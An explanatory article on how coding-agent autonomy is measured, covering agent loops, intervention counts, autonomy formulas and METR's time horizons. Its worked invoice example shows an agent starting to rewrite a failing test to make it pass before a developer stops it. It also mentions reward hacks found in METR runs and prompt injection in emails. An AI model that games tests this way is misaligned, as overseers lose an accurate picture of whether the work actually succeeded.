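# Measuring AI coding autonomy: how much of a software task a model completes unaided

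## What does it mean for an AI to complete a software task unaided?

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit files, run commands and test its work in a loop until it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A programmer types a request in ordinary language and the agent changes the project's files, whereas a plain chatbot would only suggest code to paste in. People who build, sell or study coding agents often describe them by an autonomy rate, which is any number that measures how much software work an agent does without human help. A common one is the unassisted success rate, the share of attempted tasks that an agent completes successfully with no human intervention after someone sets the task.

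Measures of coding autonomy matter to companies that buy coding agents and want to know how much of their engineers' time they will save. The available figures do not always measure that. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, for instance, introduces a tool that counts code committed "with Claude's help", which measures assisted work. Autonomy also matters to employers deciding whom to hire. Anthropic has analysed Claude Code sessions for early signs of whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

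Forecasters and safety teams also care because a very able coding agent could speed up the research behind the next AI model. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged the risk from automated AI research partly by extrapolating its "time horizon" measure six months ahead. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems.

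### How the agent loop runs

The model in a coding agent produces only text. Everything else comes from the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a budget. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two work together in Codex. The harness first assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent is allowed to do on the computer, and the user's request. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model, which replies again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls.

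Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same process into three overlapping phases of gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. Fixing a bug usually means reading the relevant code, forming a plan, editing, running tests, and rereading the code if the tests fail.

The loop ends when the model sends the user a message instead of making another tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's input to that message a turn. The harness ends the turn whether the message says the work is done or asks a question, so an agent that has stopped has not necessarily finished. Even a report of success is only the model's own judgement. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn stops when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. A grader, which may be a set of automated tests, a human reviewer or another AI model, decides whether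 the task actually succeeded.

A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in the session can get lost this way. A person may then have to repeat them, and a log of the session would record that as additional human help.

### One bug, from complaint to merged change

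Suppose a small firm sells invoicing software, and a customer complains that some totals are a cent too low. The cause is rounding. If a customer buys three items at $1.04 each with a 10% tax, the tax is 10.4 cents per item. Rounding the tax on each item gives a total of 30 cents, but adding the unrounded amounts and rounding once gives 31.

A developer picks a complaint from a long list, decides it is a reasonable job for an agent, and types, "Invoice totals are sometimes a cent off. Find out why and fix it." The developer has already contributed by choosing and describing the task, and the size of this contribution varies a lot. If the developer had written "round the tax once, on the sum, in the function that calculates totals", they would have done most of the thinking before the agent started.

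The agent runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended. They all pass because no test covers this case. The agent then searches for the code that calculates tax, reads it, finds the rounding and plans a change.

What happens next depends on the permission settings. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's "Manual" mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). In "Auto" mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the developer may see no requests. In February 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Recent versions start in Auto. With the same model doing the same work, the developer with the invoice bug might have approved a dozen actions under the old default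 and none under the new one.

Before editing, the agent stops to ask whether the new rounding should also apply to invoices that customers have already paid. The answer isn't in the code. The developer replies that it should apply only to new invoices, and the agent continues.

The agent edits the tax function and runs the tests again. One test fails because the program now calculates refunds on old invoices by the new rule. The agent starts to rewrite the test to make it pass. The developer happens to be watching, and types that the test is right and that refunds must match what the customer paid. Claude Code lets a user send a correction without halting the work, and the model reads it once the current tool calls finish. The agent restores the test, fixes the refund code, sees every test pass and reports that it is done.

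The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before they enter the shared code. A colleague asks for a clearer function name and a new test with the three $1.04 items, and the agent supplies both. The colleague approves, and the developer merges the pull request, making the change part of the program's main version.

Nine days later somebody notices that the monthly sales report still adds up tax the old way. A second developer fixes it by hand in ten minutes.

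### Which human acts count as help

An intervention here is any human act during a task that changes what the agent does, such as a correction, an answer or an interruption. Even this fairly clear definition leaves some cases open when we ask whether the agent fixed the invoice bug unaided.

| Where people took part | What they did | Is it an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and specifying the task | Picked the complaint and wrote the request | No, it came before the task began |
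| Approving actions | Clicked "yes" to edits and commands (in Manual mode) | Unclear: a "yes" leaves the agent's plan as it was, but the agent cannot go on without it |
| Answering questions | Ruled that old invoices stay as they are | Yes |
| Correcting | Stopped the agent from rewriting the refund test | Yes |
| Reviewing | Asked for a clearer name and a new test | Only if the task runs until the merge, and not just until the agent first reports success |
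| Repairing afterwards | Fixed the sales report by hand | No, but it casts doubt on whether the task had succeeded |

A tester who counts only takeovers, where a person writes code in the agent's place, would record the invoice fix as unaided. A tester who counts corrections would record one instance of help, and one who also counts answers would record two. All three counts would be valid, so a rate of unaided completion means little unless its publisher says what counts as help.

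People also intervene when the agent doesn't need rescuing. The common reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting Claude Code include supplying missing technical context, wanting to take the next step oneself, and changing the requirements partway through. If the developer had decided midway that the invoices should also show prices in euros, a simple count of interventions would treat that message as human help, although the agent had done nothing wrong.

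The count also depends on what the person counting can see. A company that supplies the model to other firms may receive only the agent's requests and never learn what happened to the code. Anthropic acknowledges that when an agent seems autonomous in its data, people may still review the work later without the company being able to observe it. In the invoice case, the colleague's review might have left some trace because the agent acted on it, but the repair to the sales report would have left none.

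Testers can remove much of this uncertainty by having the agent work without people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Many coding benchmarks rely on hidden tests, which are automated checks that the agent cannot see and that the tester runs after it finishes. To turn the invoice bug into a benchmark task, a tester would give the agent the complaint and the code as it stood before the fix, then leave it to work alone. With nobody to ask, the agent would have to guess whether old invoices should change, and that guess could decide whether it passes a hidden test.

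This definition of "unaided" is clear but narrow. People still choose the task, describe it, set up the harness and write the tests before the model starts. Hidden tests also check less than a colleague reviewing the pull request would. METR (2025) applied both standards separately to an agent's work on real software tasks. It scored the results with tests written by the projects' maintainers, and had people judge whether a sample of the pull requests could be merged without changes.

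### Capability, granted autonomy and the share of AI-written code

Some of the confusion about autonomy rates comes from the word "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and compares the wording used by two companies. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of being an agent. Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools, which a system could do while still consulting a person every few minutes.

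Capability is what a model can do alone, while granted autonomy is how much freedom users give an agent in practice. Testers measure capability by removing human help and seeing what the model finishes, usually in an artificial setting where a failure does no harm. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can run entirely by itself on simple, well-defined jobs. They rank agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the top of the scale, an observer who can watch but not intervene. The developer in the invoice example was closest to a consultant, giving preferences and feedback by message while the agent planned and did the work.

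Researchers disagree about where this autonomy comes from. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision made by an agent's developers. If they are right, much of it should be visible in the harness, the code that runs the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring that code without giving the agent a task. Anthropic instead describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design. The invoice bug supports Anthropic's account. Inspecting the harness could have shown that the developer was able to interrupt, but not that the developer was watching when the agent began to rewrite the refund test. Inspection is cheap and safe, though, and it does show what an agent could do if nobody were paying attention.

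The share of code written by AI is a different measure, which describes authorship. Companies like to quote it because it is fairly easy to collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives this share for code merged into the company's own codebase. The share depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that it is probably higher for all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, than for merged lines alone. While looking for the rounding error, the invoice agent might well have written a short script to calculate a thousand random invoices both ways. That script would count only towards the broader share.

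Neither share measures how much a person guided the work. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, which covers Anthropic's figures, describes engineers who now direct and review instead of typing. The developer did the same in the invoice fix. The agent wrote every line of the merged pull request, so its share of the code was 100%, but without the developer's correction the firm would have started refunding the wrong amounts. If the agent had instead traced the fault by itself and the developer had typed the two-line repair, the agent's share would have been zero, even though it had done the harder part of the work alone.

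## How is an autonomy rate calculated?

Nearly every autonomy rate starts from the same record of each task: whether the agent succeeded, how often a person intervened, and how many steps or minutes the work took. The rates differ in which of these facts they use and what they divide by, so two rates can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Counting successes, with and without help

The unassisted success rate is a simple share:

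unassisted success rate = tasks that succeeded with no intervention ÷ tasks attempted

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This measure counts only tasks completed with no help, so a task that succeeded after one small hint counts the same as one that made no progress.

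A plain success rate includes successes that people helped with. The autonomy rate is the plain rate multiplied by the share of successes that involved no help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, so the autonomy rate for those tasks was less than half the plain rate.

The unassisted rate can rise while the agent stays the same. Easier tasks will raise it, and so will leaving tasks out of the denominator. OpenAI's September figures, for example, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the rate is 40% of all tasks but 50% of the tasks with a known outcome. A developer who learns to write more detailed requests will also see fewer interventions and more unassisted successes from the same model, because counting begins after the task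 is set and so leaves out any help given in the request.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, replace the all-or-nothing rule with a budget of k interventions per task. They call the result TCR@k, for task completion rate:

TCR@k = tasks that succeeded with k or fewer interventions ÷ tasks attempted

TCR@0 is the unassisted success rate. TCR@∞ allows unlimited help, so it measures only whether tasks get done. TCR@k never falls as k, the number of interventions allowed, increases, and plotting it against k shows how many more tasks are completed with each extra intervention.

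Kolluri and colleagues designed the measure for a security problem and tested it on office work such as banking, messaging and travel booking. An agent that reads emails and web pages may come across hidden instructions planted by an attacker. Their software labels data as trusted or untrusted, and blocks any consequential action that could break the security policy until a human approves it. Each such approval counts as one intervention. No humans took part in the tests. The team counted the blocked actions in each log and assumed that a person would have approved them. The count therefore depends on the policy as much as on the agent. For example, a company that decided to let its agents send email without permission would raise its TCR@0 without changing the agents.

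Accounting for the budget also revealed an unfair comparison in earlier papers, which had found that defences of this type cut task completion by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues point out that those papers scored the defended agents at TCR@0, with no approvals, and the undefended ones at TCR@∞, with, in effect, unlimited approvals.

Their companion measure is the intervention load, the total number of interventions across all successful tasks. Doubling the number of tasks will roughly double it. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because, in most of them, the agent kept retrying blocked actions and a real person would have given up. That is reasonable, but it means that the load falls if an agent gets worse and starts to fail the tasks where it used to need the most help.

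Load also falls when a person approves more at once. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains a to-do list with ten items. The user can approve each action separately or vouch for the whole email once. Vouching for the email cuts the load from ten to one for the same work, but the user has to trust every line of it. An agent that could ask for this broader permission, and that planned around the policy, reduced the load by a factor of up to 1.9.

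### Interventions per step

AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, a white paper from the AI company Writer, propose an Autonomy Index that compares human help with the agent's activity:

step-based index = 1 − (human interventions ÷ total task steps)

AlShikh and colleagues give the example of a financial audit of 50 steps in which humans intervene five times, so the index is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. The index has no unit, and 1 means that nobody intervened. They measure success separately, as a Goal Completion Rate.

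Because the index divides interventions by steps, an agent can score higher by taking more steps. If a less efficient agent takes 100 steps over the same audit and needs the same five interventions, its index rises to 0.95. A more efficient agent that needs only 25 steps and four interventions scores 0.84, the lowest of the three, even though it needed the fewest interventions. The number of steps also depends on the harness, which may record the reading of three files as one step or as three.

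AlShikh and colleagues define the step-based index as the proportion of steps completed without human intervention, but their formula subtracts the number of interventions. The definition and formula agree only if each intervention affects a single step. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people and agents sharing control of a web browser, measures interventions and human steps separately. It counts an unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, then divides interventions by all actions to get a frequency, and human steps by agent steps to get an intensity. Suppose a person takes over for five consecutive steps of a 20-step task. The frequency is 1/20, or 5%, and the intensity is 5/15, or 33%. The index would be 0.95 by the formula and 0.75 by the definition.

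We also have to choose how to combine several tasks. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), which lists interventions per step among its safety measures, divides the total interventions across all tasks by the total steps. This gives long tasks more weight. If a 10-step task and a 190-step task each need one intervention, the pooled index is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99, whereas averaging the two tasks' indexes gives about 0.95.

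One remedy for padded step counts is to count only the steps that matter. Kolluri and colleagues describe autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out securely without human approval. Under this definition, rereading the same file 20 times doesn't raise an agent's autonomy rate. But someone still has to decide which actions are consequential, and a list that includes too many would allow padding again.

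AlShikh and colleagues tried their autonomy index on 3,000 simulated tasks. Their "tool-augmented" agent had the second-highest completion rate of four, at 85.1%, but the lowest autonomy index, at 0.85. They had assigned each type of agent its average performance beforehand, so the result is not evidence about real agents, but it illustrates how one agent can complete more tasks than another and still need more help. Another of their measures divides the number of tasks in which an agent recovered from its own errors by the number of all multi-step tasks, so an agent that never made an error would score zero.

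### Interventions per session

A company with logs of real use can calculate a more direct figure:

interventions per session = total interventions ÷ number of sessions

Some publishers count per request or per run instead of per session. A manager can use the measure to see how often a person has to step in. Lower is better if everything else stays equal, but it seldom does. For example, a developer who makes four corrections in one long session averages four corrections per session. If the developer splits the same job into four short sessions with one correction each, the average falls to one, although the work and the help are the same.

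*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) is a "customer zero" case study, meaning that the company was the first to use its own product, an AI system called Zafin AIOS. Requests needed an average of 2.9 interventions, with a median of 2, so some difficult requests pulled the average up. The average was 3 on the codebase for a pricing platform and 2.6 on the one for a platform for negotiating client deals. The study also counted cycles of work by human and machine together, which averaged 6.7 per request on the pricing platform and 9.4 on the negotiation platform. That works out to about 0.45 interventions per cycle for pricing and 0.28 for negotiation. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the agent was more autonomous on the negotiation platform or just went through more cycles.

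An autonomy rate also depends on whether the publisher counts help that people give only once. *MatHarness* (2026), on agents that do research in materials science, splits the total help into two parts, H = H_cap + H_run. H_cap covers technical corrections that the team wrote into the agent's reusable instructions the first time a problem came up, such as a rule against killing other people's processes on a shared computer. Averaged over many later runs, this help approaches zero per run. H_run covers the help that every run needs, which is stating the research goal, steering at major forks and deciding when to stop. *MatHarness* treats H_run as the true measure of continuing autonomy, which is fair for a system that will run hundreds of times. For a buyer who plans to use the system twice, set-up may be most of the help it needs. A publisher can also lower H_run by classifying more corrections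 as set-up.

Comparisons of interventions per session are most reliable when a tester changes one thing and randomly assigns who gets the change. *Wink* (2026) describes a live A/B test in which some engineers used a coding agent with a system that detects and corrects the agent's misbehaviour, while others used the agent without it. Interventions per session were 4.2% lower with the system. Comparing sessions from before and after a product launch would give much weaker evidence, because the users and their tasks would have changed too.

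Reporting a success rate alongside the intervention count also helps. Anthropic reported that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because people were giving up sooner. However, the intervention average covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the most challenging tasks.

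### Running time between human inputs

Anthropic's other measure of independence is the turn duration:

turn duration = time when the agent stops − time when it starts working

A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and its length is measured in seconds or minutes. A publisher has to choose which turns to describe. Anthropic looks mainly at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, because it wants to know about the most ambitious uses. A median would describe ordinary use and could stay flat while the longest turns got longer.

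Measuring autonomy by running time gives higher scores to agents that people leave alone, but also to slower agents. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy and notes that a more capable model might do the same work faster. It had recently released a "Fast Mode" that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If writing output took up all of a 30-minute turn, Fast Mode would shorten the turn to 12 minutes and the agent would look less autonomous. Splitting the work among subagents that run at the same time has the same effect. Conversely, an agent stuck waiting for a program that will never finish keeps adding to its running time until somebody notices.

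Running time is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon, which is also given in minutes or hours but is based on how long tasks take humans. A model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a human five hours.

### The most complex task an agent finishes reliably

Instead of averaging over easy and hard tasks together, a tester can sort them by difficulty and look for the point where the agent stops being reliable. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy this way:

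autonomy = the highest complexity level k at which the success rate is at least H

H is the success rate the user requires, such as 80%. Complexity is the number of workflow steps in a task, where a step is a small piece of work with its own purpose, such as changing the font of the titles in a presentation. A program groups the agent's clicks and keystrokes into these steps. Wang and colleagues prefer this measure to human working time, which depends on the person's skill as well as the task's difficulty. They also reject raw counts of actions, because those depend on the agent's tools and habits.

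The result helps users decide what to delegate. In their example, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm and requires 80% reliability. The agent's success rate at that level of complexity is below that, so their system recommends breaking the job into smaller parts.

The simplest way to raise this figure is to lower H. An agent with an autonomy of four steps at H = 80% may have an autonomy of ten at H = 50%. Luck can also raise it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks with up to four steps and 60% of tasks with five to eight, and passes the only two tasks with nine. The formula gives it an autonomy of nine at H = 80%. Wang and colleagues say the agent should clear the threshold "with statistical confidence", which would rule this case out, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

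The measure can also be too low when benchmarks don't include tasks as long as the agent can handle. Outside computing, business and office work, Wang and colleagues found few benchmark tasks with more than six steps. The complexity levels are also approximate. When the team had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels, it rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of cases.

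### Levels instead of rates

Some publishers place an agent on an ordered scale of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent compare several of these scales, which rank different things. Feng and colleagues rank the user's role, while Morris and colleagues rank the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. The two scales are easy to confuse because they share terms. A "consultant" is an AI that a human asks for advice in the scale by Morris and colleagues, but a human whom the agent consults in the scale by Feng and colleagues.

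Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation. Their scale runs from a system that can do one task, while a person directly oversees everything else, to one that performs all tasks without oversight. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, classifies systems by how a person is involved. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. With a "human in the loop" it acts after a person approves, with a "human on the loop" it acts unless a person stops it, and with a "human out of the loop" it acts without human involvement.

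Levels are easy to understand, and they suit rules and contracts, where a regulator may care more about who can stop an agent than about how often it succeeds. But levels only rank agents, so an agent at level 4 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 2, and the average level of a company's agents has no clear meaning. Most of these scales also describe how much permission an agent has, which a user can change in a moment. For example, switching Claude Code from Manual to Auto mode moves it roughly from "in the loop" to "on the loop" on the OECD's scale without changing the model.

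In *Molecular LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to tie levels to evidence. They assign a chemistry agent a level based on the largest cycle of work and feedback it has demonstrably completed without a mandatory human step. An agent that repeatedly proposes molecules and revises them after computer simulations is at level 2, and reaching level 3 requires feedback from physical experiments. Changing an agent's settings alone would not raise its level, but the level doesn't measure how often the agent fails.

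### Two agents, ten tasks

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks, and every task takes either agent 20 steps. A receives no interventions, and it succeeds on six tasks and fails on four. B succeeds on three tasks without intervention, succeeds on six with one intervention each, and fails on one without intervention.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
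| Unassisted success rate (TCR@0) | 60% | 30% | How many tasks got done with nobody stepping in? |
| TCR@1 | 60% | 90% | How many got done with at most one intervention each? |
| Intervention load | 0 | 6 | How many interventions did the finished work require? |
| Step-based index | 1.00 | 0.97 | How rare was help compared with the agent's activity? |
| Interventions per session | 0 | 0.6 | How often did a person step in, on average? |
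| Share of sessions without intervention | 100% | 40% | How often did nobody step in? |

A ranks above B on TCR@0 but below it on TCR@1 because B completed six tasks with help. Those six count as failures when no interventions are allowed and as successes when one is, so B's total rises from three to nine. A stays at six because nobody helped with its four failures.

That last point limits what we can conclude from TCR@1 here. A might have finished all ten tasks if someone had given it a hint on each of the four it failed, and B might have managed some of its six assisted tasks alone if the person had waited. To find out, a tester would have to run both agents twice more, once with no help available and once with the same help available to both.

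Which agent is better depends on how long an intervention takes compared with redoing a failed task by hand. If an intervention takes c minutes and redoing a task takes f minutes, A requires 4f minutes of a person's time over the ten tasks, and B requires 6c + f. B requires less time whenever c is less than half of f. If redoing a task takes an hour, for example, B saves more time as long as each intervention takes under 30 minutes. If the agents run overnight with nobody awake to answer, A is probably the better choice.

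The step-based index is nearly the same for both agents because B's six interventions are spread over 200 steps. If B had worked less efficiently and taken 40 steps per task with the same six interventions, its index would have risen to 0.985. The example gives no running time or complexity level because it doesn't record time and all its tasks are the same size. Running time would show how long people left each agent alone, a complexity level would show how large a task one could assign at a chosen reliability, and a level on an ordered scale would show the person's role.

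A's scores on the last three rows are perfect even though they include its four failures. An agent that read each request, did nothing and stopped would also get an index of 1.00, no interventions per session and a 100% share of sessions without intervention. In real use, a developer who sees an agent going wrong may close the session and do the job by hand instead of correcting it. If the log records only interventions, that failure looks like a session in which the agent worked independently. A product's reported share of sessions without human help could therefore grow because its users were losing patience more quickly.

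## How long a task can a model finish when nobody may help?

METR tests agents without users, so impatient users can't affect the results. It gives an agent a task, leaves it alone until it stops and scores the result. METR also finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, so it can describe how large a task a model can handle as well as how many it completes. It publishes the result as a time horizon, usually the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time.

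The time horizon is useful partly because it depends less than a plain success rate on how many hard tasks the tester includes. If METR added twenty week-long tasks to its collection, every model's success rate would probably drop, but a model's time horizon would barely change as long as the model failed the new tasks about as often as expected from its results on shorter ones.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

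METR starts by collecting tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. A program scores each answer.

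A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each. Those don't add up to a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. Debugging a complex system can be one long task if each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

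Next, METR pays professionals in the relevant field to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. METR throws out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

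METR doesn't have a measured human time for every task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's public data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that about four people typically attempt each task, but 29% of tasks have no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long a person would take, or sometimes the time a person took while checking the task for faults.

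METR then chooses a harness for each model using a small, separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six independent times on every task in the main set. Nobody helps during a run, and the harness stops the agent if it reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process. Afterwards, software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, runs where the agent got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. One evaluation usually takes at least a week or two.

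The last step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from nearly 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. It measures task length in doublings, so going from one hour to two is the same distance as going from ten to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's original version like this:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

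Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. METR fits α and β separately for each model: α sets how high the curve sits, and β, the slope, sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% time horizon, h, success and failure are equally likely, so the left side is zero and h = 2^(α/β). Writing the formula in terms of h makes it easier to use:

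p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 2-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance of success is about 23%.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours. A user who can't accept half of the work failing would do better to plan around the 80% horizon.

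The slope matters as much as the horizon here. A second model with the same 8-hour horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours, more than double the first model's. It would do better than the first model on 2-hour tasks but worse on 32-hour tasks.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although many users would like one. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, since at that level a model may fail only one task in a hundred.

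### What the hours refer to

An eight-hour time horizon refers to how long a task would take a human, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work by itself for eight hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and look up less.

The people METR times are also new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says their times probably overstate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job. With the invoice bug, a contractor might spend most of a morning finding where the program calculates tax, while the developer who wrote that code could go straight to it. If a company assumes that an agent with a four-hour horizon can do half of the jobs that take its own engineers four hours, it will probably expect too much.

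A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR examined GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task should help with the mixed third but not with the tasks that the agent always fails.

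### How the estimates grew from minutes to hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. They predicted that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work.

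METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

The new tasks changed the estimates for the same models. When AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, came out at the start of January, the published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50 minutes. By the end of the month it was 5 hours and 20 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

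The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also moved its tests to a new harness, but that accounted for only a small part of the change.

The table shows that uncertainty grew along with the estimates. The first five rows come from METR's January release, which predates METR's March correction of a calculation mistake. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 essay by METR researcher Cotra.

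| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

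### Why precision falls as models improve

Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two and a half months earlier. But the interval for the new estimate runs from 5.3 hours, about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, which is more than one and a half working weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

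To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, a tester needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and METR had few longer ones. By Cotra's count, its collection held 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

With so few long tasks, each one has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose a collection's longest tasks are ten that take 16 hours each, and a model with a slope of 0.6 succeeds on six of them. Taken alone, that 60% success rate implies a horizon of about 26 hours. One more success would raise the rate to 70% and the horizon to 43 hours. With 100 such tasks, one more success would raise the horizon only from 26 hours to 27. In real estimates, results on shorter tasks reduce this instability somewhat.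 But no task in the collection directly tests the model at 26 or 43 hours, so both horizons also depend on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond 16 hours.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old collection to 2.3 times with the new one. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professional work, and any that failed would yield no usable time. In January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The task times are therefore least certain in the range where the newest models need testing.

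*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting how long a task would take a person from how well AI models do on it, so that testers wouldn't need a new human study for every benchmark. This should be much cheaper, but human times are useful partly because they are independent of the models, as METR's measured times are. Predicted times would carry over any mistaken assumption about how AI performance relates to human effort.

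By April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

Cotra also doubts whether the measure makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But in a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. Most projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the individual tasks.

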